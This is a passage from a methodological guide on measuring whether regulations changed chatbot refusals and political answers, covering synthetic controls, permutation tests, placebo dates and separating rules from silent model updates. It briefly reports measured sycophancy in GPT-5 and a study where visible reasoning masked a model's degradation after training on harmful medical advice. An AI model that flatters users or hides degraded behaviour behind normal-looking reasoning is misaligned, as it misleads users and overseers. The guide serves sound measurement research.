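Yⱼₜ is control provider j's refusal rate and wⱼ is its weight. Suppose the team finds another control provider, whose refusals of sensitive prompts rose from 16% to 20%. If each control provider has a weight of one half, their average is 12% before the rule, which matches the exposed provider, and 15.5% afterwards. The estimated effect is 20 − 15.5 = 4.5 percentage points. In a real study, the weighted average of the controls should match the exposed provider's refusal rate throughout the period before the event, as well as on average.

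The method assumes that a weighted average of the controls that matched the exposed provider before the rule would have kept matching it if there had been no rule. The weights usually can't be negative and must add up to one, so the average always lies between the lowest and highest control. This could be a problem for studies of Chinese chatbots, because if they already refused more political prompts than every foreign chatbot, no weighted average of foreign chatbots would match them.

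A close match can also be accidental, because with 15 control providers and only 12 weekly averages, the weights can fit random fluctuations that won't recur. *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) combines the two methods in a "doubly robust" estimator, which is meant to work if either parallel trends or the synthetic-control assumption holds. This helps when researchers can't tell which assumption holds, but not if both are false.

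### Uncertainty with one exposed provider

The hypothetical team may have thousands of replies but only one provider exposed to the rule. It can't use extra replies to estimate how much that provider's refusal rate would have varied without the rule. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) explains that a single treated group yields only one estimate, so its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

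Standard software may still report a small margin of error. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated comparisons between a few treated units and 100 controls when the treatment had no effect. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find an effect in 5% of cases, but a standard test did so in 84% with one treated unit, 35% with two and 15% with five. The regression fits a single treated unit perfectly, so the error formula counts no variation in that unit and treats its outcome as almost certain. Standard errors clustered by unit have the same flaw, and Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich advise against reporting them when only one unit is treated.

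Counting each prompt as a separate unit does not solve the problem, because prompts sent to one chatbot share a model and filters. Suppose 200 prompts cover ten topics, with 20 prompts on each, and the changes in refusal within a topic have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 prompts then carry about as much information as 30 independent ones, since 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 30. This calculation ignores any change that affects every topic at once.

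A *permutation test* uses the control providers to show how much refusal rates vary without the rule. The team treats each control provider in turn as if it were the exposed one, recalculates the estimate and ranks the real estimate among the results. If the real estimate is the largest of five, the p-value is 1/5, or 0.2. With a single exposed provider and N controls, the p-value can't fall below 1/(N + 1), however large the effect. Alvarez and colleagues say that a result at the 5% level therefore requires at least 20 controls. Few studies will have 20 comparable chatbot providers, so reporting every provider's change and the exposed provider's rank is more informative than calling the result significant or insignificant.

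The test also assumes that, without the rule, the exposed provider's changes would have come from the same distribution as the controls' changes. A company that updates its chatbot every month may have much larger swings than one that updates it once a year. Random assignment would justify the test, but governments don't choose whom to regulate at random. *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) offers a test that allows some groups to be noisier than others. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the researcher has to limit how much noisier the treated group can be, and can then report how high that limit can go before the result is no longer statistically significant.

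A team can also compare the exposed provider with its own past. The team measures how far refusals in the first week after the rule departed from the statistical model's prediction, then counts the weeks, including that one, with a departure at least as large. The p-value is that count divided by the total number of weeks, so the smallest possible value is 1/13 (about 0.08) with 12 earlier weeks and 1/53 (about 0.02) with 52. The team should fit the model to all the weeks together, assuming the rule had no effect, because fitting it only to the earlier weeks can make their errors artificially small and the new week look unusual.

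*Serial correlation*, the tendency of neighbouring weeks to resemble each other, makes such tests less reliable. If refusal rates in adjacent weeks have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation fades steadily as weeks get further apart, 52 weekly averages estimate the overall average about as precisely as six independent ones. Hubarava and Ineichen use Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between nearby periods, but Alvarez and colleagues caution that these can perform poorly in short series. A permutation test across providers avoids the problem by reducing each provider's series to a single difference between its averages before and after the event.

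### Scanning many topics for spikes

A monitoring team that tests 40 topics every two weeks makes 1,040 comparisons a year. At the 5% level, it should expect about 52 false alarms even if nothing changes. For many of these, someone could find a bill, court ruling or draft rule on the same topic from around that time. This makes it hard to interpret the rise in GPT-5's refusals about abortion while Texas debated a bill. To judge it, one would need to know how often refusals rose as much on topics that no legislature was debating.

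The Bonferroni correction, the strictest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 40 topics, a result needs a p-value below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.00125, the next with 0.0025, the next with 0.00375 and so on. It then accepts the result with the largest p-value that passes, along with all those that have smaller p-values. This is meant to keep the expected share of false findings among the reported ones to 5%. Hubarava and Ineichen apply the procedure separately to each family of features, such as punctuation or readability.

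With few providers, a permutation test can't produce p-values small enough to withstand correction for testing many topics. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so an effect in only one of 40 topics could not remain significant after correction. The team should choose one main outcome in advance and treat unexpected spikes in the others as hypotheses to test on new data.

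### Placebo dates

Researchers can run the same analysis on a *placebo date*, a date with no relevant event. If they often find a similar change at placebo dates, a change at the milestone is weak evidence that the milestone mattered.

Hubarava and Ineichen's study shows why it is worth repeating the test at earlier dates. Only its method is relevant here, because it covers human writing, some of it probably done with AI help, rather than chatbot outputs or regulation. They analysed the abstracts of 638,937 scientific preprints and tested for a change in trend in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They then repeated the test with the date moved to January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021.

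Slopes often changed at the earlier dates too. In AI abstracts, the slope for the word "across" changed by 6.10 standard deviations per year at the real date, and by 2.98, 3.65, 4.19 and 4.80 at the four false dates. A researcher who had tested only 2021 might have reported a turning point that year. The change was largest at the real date in 19 of 20 comparisons, and Hubarava and Ineichen conclude that the changes were generally larger around November 2022, although they didn't all begin then.

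The score of 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it seems. The 20 comparisons cover five features in four sets of abstracts, and three of those sets changed in very similar ways. Hubarava and Ineichen also picked the features with the largest average changes at the real date, which gave that date an advantage. And they don't say whether the placebo tests left out the months after ChatGPT's release. If a series is flat until November 2022 and then climbs, an equation with its break in 2021 will also show a steeper slope after the break. Placebo tests should therefore use only data from before the real event.

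Brogly and McElroy (2025), in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, found something similar in 175 features of news headlines and links. Of the features that changed after the release of ChatGPT or Copilot, 91 had also changed after the dates of earlier models. One of these models was Gopher, which DeepMind announced but, as far as Brogly and McElroy know, never opened to the public. They dropped all 91 features. Their regressions didn't correct for serial correlation, which probably made false positives more common.

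For chatbots, researchers can repeat the whole analysis at many placebo dates before the milestone and rank the results. Suppose the gap between the exposed and control providers grew by at least 5 points at two of nine placebo dates. If it also grew by 5 points at the milestone, three of the ten dates would show a change at least that large, so the change at the milestone would be unremarkable.

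Finding no change at placebo dates doesn't prove that the real date mattered. Czuma tested three placebo dates in 2021 and 2022 and found no increase in em dashes at any of them, but the increase in Congress came about two years after the date the study set out to test.

### Dates chosen from the outcome

The event date must come from a source other than the outputs, such as an official text or a provider's filing. If researchers choose the date because the outputs changed then, they can find an effect where none exists.

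*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows how this happens. It is again about human writing, so its lesson for studying chatbots is only about method. The paper responds to a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which asked whether scientists write more papers once they start using language models. That study dated each scientist's adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts as AI-assisted.

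The trouble is that a month with more papers offers more chances for a flag. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is:

q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The supposed month of adoption therefore tends to be unusually productive. The months before it contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be less productive than average. This restriction doesn't apply to later months, so output returns to normal, which looks like a lasting rise compared with the months before. Under simple assumptions about how output varies, if p is 0.3, output appears to rise by about 43% even though nothing has changed.

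Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 scientists whose productivity never changed, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. When they dated adoption by the first flag, they found a positive effect in 99.8% of cases, using a standard 5% test. When they assigned the dates at random, they found one in 4.9%. Newer estimators gave similar results because the problem was the dates, not the regression.

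They then rebuilt the original analysis from real papers and ran three placebo tests, keeping the rule that the first flag sets the date:

- Flagging papers at random gave an average effect of 0.30, close to the 0.36 in their replication of the original result.
- Flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37.
- Running the AI detector on papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, gave 0.11.

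Renault and colleagues argue that this design would show a rise in productivity whether or not language models affect it. They don't claim that the models have no effect.

A chatbot study could make the same mistake by dating a provider's compliance to the first week in which refusals pass some threshold. Suppose a chatbot's true refusal rate is always 12%, and a team asks 200 prompts once each week. If the team dates compliance to the first week above 15%, that week will average about 16%. The earlier weeks will average about 11.6%, because none of them can exceed 15%, and the later weeks will average 12%. The chart will show a sharp jump at the supposed compliance date and a slightly higher level afterwards than before, even though the provider changed nothing.

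Searching a long series for its biggest jump and then looking for a law near that date is just as risky, because any noisy series has a biggest jump. If nobody knows when a provider complied, the official date is the safer choice, even though an early or late response will make the estimate less accurate.

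## Separating the regulation from ordinary model updates

Providers often comply with a rule by updating their chatbots, but they also update them for many other reasons. An update near a milestone is therefore the main alternative explanation for a change in outputs, and it may also be how the rule took effect.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of political prompts in June. A rule takes effect in July, and in August the provider releases a new version that refuses 32%. A researcher who ignores versions would attribute the whole 12-point increase to the rule, including any part caused by new training data or an unrelated bug fix. Comparing only replies from the same version would show no change, because the old version refused 20% throughout and the new one has refused 32% since its release. That comparison would show no change even if the provider had built the new version solely to comply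 with the rule.

An update that would have happened anyway is a *confounder*, and the researcher needs to adjust for it. An update that the provider made because of the rule is a *mediator*, a step through which the rule had its effect, and adjusting for it removes the effect the researcher wants to measure. Many releases are probably a mixture, in which the provider had already planned a new version and the rule changed part of it.

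The counterfactual is the version the provider would have released without the rule. Nobody built it, and adding version numbers to a regression can't recover it. The rule can also change when a model is released. If the provider holds back a new model for three months of legal review, users keep getting the old model's answers for those three months. That delay is an effect of the rule even if the review changes nothing in the model.

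### How likely an update is to coincide with a milestone

If updates that change outputs arrive at random, every six weeks on average, the chance that a window of w weeks contains at least one is:

1 − e^(−w/6)

For a window of eight weeks, this is 1 − e^(−8/6), or about 74%. Shortening the window to two weeks cuts the chance to 28%, but few providers respond to a rule that quickly. Adding a control provider also adds its updates. If it updates just as often and independently, the chance that neither company updates in the eight weeks is e^(−16/6), or about 7%. (Real releases aren't quite random. A provider that updated exactly every six weeks would have an update in every eight-week window.)

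If a chatbot's answers barely move between releases, measuring for longer helps mainly by capturing more releases. Suppose a researcher measures a chatbot every week for a year, and the provider makes three releases in that time. The 52 waves mostly measure the same four versions repeatedly, so the series contains about three independent changes. If one of them follows the milestone, only the other two show what an ordinary release does. Even if the regulation had no effect, the change after the milestone would be the largest of the three one time in three. Daily measurements would date the changes more precisely without adding to their number.

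### GPT-5 and the rules of summer 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and about two weeks after the US order on "woke AI". At the time, AI Watchman was testing models by asking them to repeat Wikipedia articles. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests on average and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. A chart that follows OpenAI's newest model would therefore show refusals falling by about two thirds within weeks of both milestones.

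The EU's duties are an unlikely cause, because they gave providers a reason to refuse slightly more on a few dangerous subjects. The US order is more consistent with the direction of the change. But OpenAI had its own reason, which it described in the system card (the technical report it publishes with a model). The card said that GPT-5 would make fewer explicit refusals. OpenAI also changed its moderation policy in February 2025, five months before the order, to give priority to "intellectual freedom". This was shortly after a change of US administration, so politics may have influenced the company before there was any rule to comply with.

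The fall may also have little to do with sensitive subjects. Refusals that cited the length of the text made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the refusal rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%, almost eliminating the difference. These rates are approximate because the shares and averages may not cover exactly the same weeks. Neither the EU nor the US had asked providers to refuse fewer long articles. AI Watchman's count also leaves out replies that dropped or replaced part of the text without openly declining, which became more common with GPT-5.

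### GPT-5.2 and the OMB memo

In the other, even closer coincidence, OpenAI reportedly released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, the date of the OMB memo on unbiased AI. Even if either date is off by a day or two, the problem of separating the memo's effect from the model update's remains.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) published scores that cover this period in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They used matching prompts to ask each model to argue for and against both subjects in 50 political pairs, such as socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 then scored the replies on two measures. *Sentiment consistency* is high if the model uses similar rhetoric for both subjects in a pair. *Helpfulness consistency*, despite its name, is the average helpfulness of the individual replies, so a model that is equally unhelpful to both sides scores low.

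| Release | Average | Change in average | Helpfulness consistency | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.8 | | 53.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40.4 | −0.4 | 52.4 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.2 | +6.8 | 66.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | +17.5 | 86.8 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.1 | −12.6 | 72.3 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0 | −9.1 | 50.8 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | +14.2 | 76.3 | 38.0 |

The December 2025 scores are weak evidence that the memo changed the model. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, sentiment consistency rose by 3.5 points, which could suggest that the memo made the model more even-handed, but helpfulness fell by 21.5 points, which could suggest that it made the model more evasive. The average score fell by 9.1 points, which is ordinary because it moves up or down by about 10 points from one row of the table to the next. OpenAI must also have finished most of its work on GPT-5.2 before the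 memo came out, so the memo's final wording can hardly have shaped the model. The July order could have shaped it, since it had already announced that a memo was coming.

The 17.5-point rise at GPT-5 is the largest in the table, and its direction is consistent with an effect of the July order. But OpenAI's o3, which came out before the order, already scored 61.0. Both models reason at length before they answer, which may explain more of the rise than the order does. The next release, GPT-5.1, scored 12.6 points lower while the order was still in force.

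xAI's scores were just as unsettled. Grok 4 scored 50.5, Grok 4.1 Fast 67.5, Grok 4.2 60.1 and Grok 4.3 48.4.

Some of these differences may come from the choice of judge. Phan and colleagues had four models judge a set of recent releases and reported that the ranking held up, but it held only partly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.4 points higher than Grok 4.3 when GPT-5.5 was the judge and 7.1 points lower when Gemini 3.1 Pro was. They did not repeat this check for the older releases, so the changes in the table might well be smaller or larger with another judge.

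### Updates that nobody announces

Unlike GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which had names and release dates, a *silent update* is an unannounced change to the model, system prompt, filter or routing behind an unchanged name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists some known cases from 2025. xAI's Grok ran on X with altered system prompts three times, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified the problem, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An event study covering those weeks could easily have attributed the degraded replies to a rule that was in the news at the time.

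*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions in June.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the first version of the paper for testing only prime numbers. GPT-4 had mostly answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so its default guess had changed, but its ability may not have. Control prompts could create the same problem if the correct answer to every one is "yes", because a small change in a model's default answer would then look like a large change in its knowledge.

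*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection to the study. OpenAI had openly labelled the March and June models as different versions, so the study compared two releases and didn't catch a silent update.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, provides a better example of the danger. It compares tests of GPT-5 from early October 2025 with another benchmark's results from mid-August, obtained through the same API name. In August, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushback. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed, which suggests that the two rounds of tests were comparable. Any rule that took effect in September would have appeared to cause the change in GPT-5.

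Before calling such a difference a change, a researcher needs to know how much an unchanged model's outputs vary. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a *null test*, which means drawing two separate samples from the same version and analysing them as if they came from before and after an event. The measured difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how much apparent change is noise. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues found in a similar test that outputs from the same version differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

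Kaplan's experiments also show that researchers should record how much a model reasons before answering. When Kaplan trained a small open model on harmful medical advice, its answers with reasoning switched on looked normal until 90% of the training data was harmful, but its answers with reasoning switched off got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A provider that shortens the default reasoning to save money could therefore change a model's answers without changing its weights.

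### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Newer methods test whether a model has changed, without identifying what changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of replies to see whether they could have come from the same model. This works on any API, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues estimate that running it every hour would cost about $146 a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices.

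A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" every hour, record these log probabilities for the first token of the reply, and test whether their averages have shifted. Their method would cost 14 cents. They monitored 189 *endpoints* (each is one model served by one provider) for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Only 23% of the endpoints they checked on a large marketplace return log probabilities, so the method can't be used on most models.

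Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detect changes in a model using only its replies. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time. Three tries agree by chance one time in four when the tie is intact, so agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of this happening on all five prompts in a set with their ties intact is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. The team queried 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

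These rates imply about a 12% chance of a change in an eight-week window in the log-probability study and about a 31% chance in the later one. Both are well below 74%, but the studies mostly cover open-weight models hosted by outside companies, and they can't detect changes in a consumer app. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found no change on 19 of OpenAI's own endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. If changes to these endpoints arrive at a steady rate, that rate is probably below 3/6.9, or about 0.4 a year.

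This result casts doubt on one of AI Watchman's findings. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, and the AI Watchman team suggested that OpenAI might have changed its policy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues were recording GPT-4.1's log probabilities in August and reported no change on any OpenAI endpoint. The rise may have been chance, since each topic has only about ten articles and AI Watchman normally sends each one once per round. OpenAI could also have added a filter that reacts only to certain subjects, which the letter "x" would not trigger. This kind of test can date a change to the model, but it can't rule out a new filter on the subjects a law covers.

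### Three changes in thirty days

Consumer apps seem to change more often than APIs. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked four chatbots to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The study used the ordinary chat pages for Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, the last at two effort settings. Three of the four chatbots changed during the month.

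Vasilyev spotted the change in Sonnet 5 by asking it every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. Anthropic was probably running a different model or configuration under the same name.

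Mistral's chatbot changed on 27 September and did not change back. Its average confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, its scores became milder, and its comments on those actions became almost three times as long. In this case, Mistral's release notes provide an explanation. The company moved accounts to a new interface in phases from 14 September, so two researchers with different accounts could have dated the same change differently.

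On five days between 15 and 21 September, Opus 5 became much more neutral. At the higher effort setting, the share of presidential actions it scored as having no material effect rose from 2.5% to 14.3%. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Opus 5 gave the same knowledge cutoff throughout, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the change. Vasilyev picked the five days by looking at the data, so the significance tests compare all the days before the release with all the days after it. Even so, 11 of the 12 measures differed at the 5% level.

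Mistral made the switch one day before GSA issued its final contract clause on accuracy and objectivity. A weekly series would have shown the chatbot becoming milder and less certain about US presidents in the same week as the clause. Vasilyev's daily data and Mistral's release notes make it easy to trace the change to the switch instead.

Three changes in 120 days of service (four chatbots for 30 days each) is an average of one every 40 days, close to the six weeks assumed above. With only three changes, though, the true average interval could be anywhere from about two weeks to six months.

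### What each remedy isolates

A regulation can change a model's outputs through an update, so no single adjustment separates the effects of the two. Each available method isolates a different way the regulation could have changed the outputs.

| Remedy | What it can isolate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot | Changes around an old model, such as a new filter | Compliance through retraining or a new release |
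| Release-level panel | Changes from one release to the next, including retraining | Changes between releases, and filters that exist only in the app |
| Control prompts | Changes confined to the regulated subjects | Effects of the rule that spill over to other subjects |
| Regional or government version | Changes for one market or customer | Changes the provider makes for everyone |

A pinned snapshot should keep the weights constant, so if its answers change at a milestone, the cause is probably in the software around it. Pinning is not a perfect guarantee, however. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a pinned model in which one measured bias halved over seven weeks while a related one stayed the same to three decimal places. The recorded model name had not changed, and the cause can't be determined from the data. Such cases may be unusual. In the same study,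 Claude models given identical prompts two to four weeks apart gave matching answers between 97.5% and 98.8% of the time.

A release-level panel compares the releases after a milestone with those before it, counting each release as one observation, as in the table of consistency scores. This keeps the effects of retraining in the estimate, but there are few observations and they vary widely. The seven averages in that table have a standard deviation of about 9 points. With four releases before a milestone and four after, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points, and the smallest detectable effect would be about 18 points.

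Control prompts account for the general shift that comes with a new release, and a triple difference extends the comparison to a second provider. They can fail when a release changes political answers in particular for a reason unrelated to the rule.

Comparing two versions of one model on the same day is often the most convincing way to separate a regulation's effect from an ordinary update, because an ordinary update usually reaches both versions. A researcher might compare a chatbot's EU and US versions, a Chinese company's domestic and international apps, or the version a US agency buys and the public one. The difference shows what the provider does only where the rule applies. It can't show whether the rule also changed the shared model, and the researcher has to check that both versions run on the same model.

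The remedies are more informative together. Take an invented provider whose chatbot refused 20% of political prompts everywhere before a rule. Afterwards, it refuses 34% in the regulated country and 30% elsewhere. The old snapshot now refuses 23%, and the new release refuses 5 points more of the control prompts than the old one does. If the effects simply add up, the rise of 14 points breaks down as follows:

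- 4 points appear only in the regulated country.
- 3 points also affect the old snapshot, so they probably come from a filter for all users.
- 5 points match the new release's general increase in caution.
- 2 points are extra caution on political subjects in the new release.

The rule is the most likely cause of the 4 points that appear only in the regulated country. The other 10 could come from the rule, ordinary development or both. Unless something else was reducing refusals, the rule added between 4 and 14 points. This range is wide, but it reflects the uncertainty better than either the 3 points from comparing the old snapshot with itself or the 14 from ignoring versions.

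### Documents that show why a provider made a change

Narrowing that range usually takes evidence about the provider's reasons. A document is most useful if the provider or regulator wrote it before anyone measured the change, and if it names both the rule and the behaviour. Few documents meet all these conditions, but weaker ones can still rule out some explanations.

Release notes and system cards can give a reason other than regulation for a change in outputs, as they do for GPT-5's refusals and Mistral's new interface. Published system prompts help date changes. Anthropic's page shows only one version of Opus 5's prompt, from 24 July 2026, so a published edit can't explain the odd week in September, though routing or a different model could.

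If a provider publishes its system prompt and adds a paragraph on political balance after a rule, researchers can also measure that paragraph's effect by running the same snapshot with and without it. Phan and colleagues tried this with the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness fell by about as much, which left the average almost unchanged. This method measures the effect of the instructions, but researchers still need evidence that the rule led the company to write them. The rest of the consumer app may also alter the effect.

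Regulators' documents can supply that link. An enforcement decision might name a company, describe the model's answers at issue and set a deadline for changing them. Vendors' disclosures to US agencies about changes they made for other governments would also be very useful, but vendors will probably want to keep those disclosures confidential.

Asking the provider is worth trying, though it may not reveal much. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Companies also have reasons to slant their explanations. A company might blame a rule for an unpopular restriction it wanted anyway, or avoid admitting that it changed political answers to please a government.

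If a company's release notes don't mention a rule, that is only weak evidence that the rule played no part in a change. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that the rule caused the change. Suppose also that companies mention the rule in their release notes in 30% of the cases where it was the cause, and in 2% of the cases where it wasn't. If the notes mention the rule, the probability that it was the cause rises to about 94%. If they don't, it falls only to about 42%.

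## Allowing for early, late and gradual compliance

Providers rarely change a chatbot on the day a rule takes effect. Some change it earlier because they expect the rule, which economists call *anticipation*. A company can learn roughly what is coming from a draft, and a voluntary code such as the EU's gives it a reason to comply before it has to. In China, a company that needs a security assessment must prepare its chatbot before the review. A company that wants US government contracts may adjust its model before any agency has written the terms.

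Some providers change their chatbots late. Retraining can take months, so a company may save the change for its next planned release. A transition period lets it wait legally, and it may wait even longer if no regulator can fine it yet. Compliance can also come in stages. For example, a company might add a filter in the first week and release a retrained model half a year later.

### How timing biases the estimate

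Suppose a rule eventually raises a chatbot's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The provider makes 4 points of that change three months before the official date and the other 6 on the date itself, and nothing else changes. A research team compares the six months after the date with the six months before. In the second half of that baseline, refusals were already 4 points above their old level, so the baseline is 2 points too high on average and the estimate is 8 points:

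estimate = full effect − early part × (months of early compliance ÷ months of baseline) = 10 − 4 × 3/6 = 8

A three-month baseline is 4 points too high throughout, so the estimate falls to 6. A 12-month baseline would give an estimate of 9. Malani and Reif (2015) describe the same problem in economic data in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*. If people began to react before the data start, no part of the baseline shows the old level.

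Late compliance also makes the estimate too small. If the provider changes nothing until it releases a new model four months after the date, and the full 10-point effect appears then, the average effect is 3.3 points over a six-month window and zero over a three-month window. Reporting the effect month by month is therefore better than reporting one average. A longer window helps to catch late changes, but with an update every six weeks, a six-month window will contain about four updates, any of which could have raised refusals for some other reason.

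### Moving the reference period back

Researchers usually handle early compliance by leaving a gap before the official date. In the example, the team would drop the last three months of the baseline, compare the "after" period with the three months before those, and recover the full 10 points. In an event-study regression, choosing an earlier reference period does the same. *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) gives the general rule. If the event comes in period e and units may react up to δ periods early, the reference period moves from e − 1 to e − δ − 1. The parallel-trends assumption must then also hold during the skipped periods.

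The table shows the drawbacks of the repair when the gap between the exposed and control providers has an independent random error of 1 point each month and the "after" period lasts six months. The last column adds a drift of 0.2 points a month that is unrelated to the rule.

| Baseline | Bias from early compliance | Standard error | Bias from the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 before the date | −2 points | 0.58 | +1.2 points |
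| Months 4 to 6 before the date | none | 0.71 | +1.5 points |
| Months 4 to 9 before the date | none | 0.58 | +1.8 points |

Leaving a gap is worthwhile here because it removes 2 points of bias and adds at most 0.6. If the provider had made only half a point of the change early, the gap could add more bias than it removed. The gap also makes it more likely that unrelated updates affect the comparison. With one update every six weeks on average, a three-month gap has an 89% chance of containing at least one.

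The choice of reference year can greatly change an estimate. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) estimates how a higher minimum wage affected teenage employment in 2007. With 2006 as the reference year, the estimated fall is 3.66%. Allowing for a year of anticipation moves the reference year to 2005, and the estimated fall becomes 7.4% because it now includes the drop in 2006. Including that drop is correct only if employers cut jobs in 2006 because they expected the minimum wage to rise.

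Researchers should use documents to set the length of the gap, such as the publication date of the draft. A team that starts the gap when refusals began to rise is choosing the date from the outcome, which carries the risks already described. Placebo dates should also fall before the draft was published, since any later date may show real anticipation.

*Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) treats the decision to adopt a policy as the event and its implementation as a later step. For a chatbot, the most relevant decision is often the provider's internal one, but outsiders seldom know when it was made. The date the regulation's final text was published is a practical substitute, though a company that acted on the draft would still have moved before that date.

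### What a rise before the date can mean

A *pre-trend* is a difference in how the exposed and control series move before the event, and it appears in the leads of an event-study regression. Suppose the exposed provider's refusal rate equals the control provider's in one quarter, is 4 percentage points higher in the next, and is 10 points higher in the first quarter under the rule. Measured from the last quarter before the rule, the estimated effect is 10 minus 4, or 6 points.

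The 4-point rise could be anticipation, or it could be a trend that would have continued without the rule. Fenaroli, in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, shows how much depends on the answer:

effect = estimate + anticipation − trend violation

The trend violation is how much the gap would have widened after the date if there had been no rule. If the 4 points were anticipation and there was no other trend, the effect is 6 + 4 = 10 points. If they were a trend that would have added another 4 points, the effect is 6 − 4 = 2 points. The three quarterly figures fit both explanations equally well, so the team needs other evidence to choose between them.

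Malani and Reif's study shows what such evidence can look like. They examined US states that capped *punitive damages*, the extra sums courts award to punish a defendant, and found that the number of doctors in high-risk specialties had been rising before states adopted the caps. Economists would normally suspect that the states were responding to the supply of doctors, or that something else drove both. Malani and Reif argue that doctors anticipated the caps, for several reasons:

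- Most of the caps covered all industries, and states adopted them after well-known cases unrelated to medicine, such as a lawsuit over spilled hot coffee.
- A state worried about losing doctors would probably have acted after a fall in their number, but the number had risen.
- Two Pennsylvania newspapers printed 84 articles mentioning tort reform in the four years before the state adopted its cap in 1997, so doctors could have known it was coming.

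In Malani and Reif's preferred specification, ignoring anticipation gave an effect of 1.1% on the number of doctors. Adding a separate term for each of the four years before adoption raised it to 1.5%, though none of those terms was statistically significant. A model in which anticipation fades by a constant proportion for each further year ahead gave 2.2% to 2.6% in its simplest version, but another version gave no significant effect. The case for anticipation therefore rests mostly on the history, and Malani and Reif say they have no test that sharply separates the two explanations.

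A chatbot study could look for similar evidence. Anticipation is a good explanation if refusals start to rise a week after a draft appears, and only on the subjects named in it, but a poor one if the rise began two months before anyone outside the regulator had seen the draft.

Anticipation of a rule can also have the opposite effect to the rule itself. Malani and Reif mention landowners who killed endangered species before a law could stop them from developing their land. A chatbot company might rush out a permissive model to win users before a deadline. Refusals would then dip just before the rule took effect, and comparing later refusals with those months would overstate the rule's effect.

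Anticipation sometimes leaves no pre-trend because the control provider expected the rule too. For example, a developer that China's final Measures exempted might have spent the spring of 2023 preparing for the broader draft. It would then be a poor control for those months, even if its refusals moved in parallel with other developers'.

### Why flat leads are weak evidence

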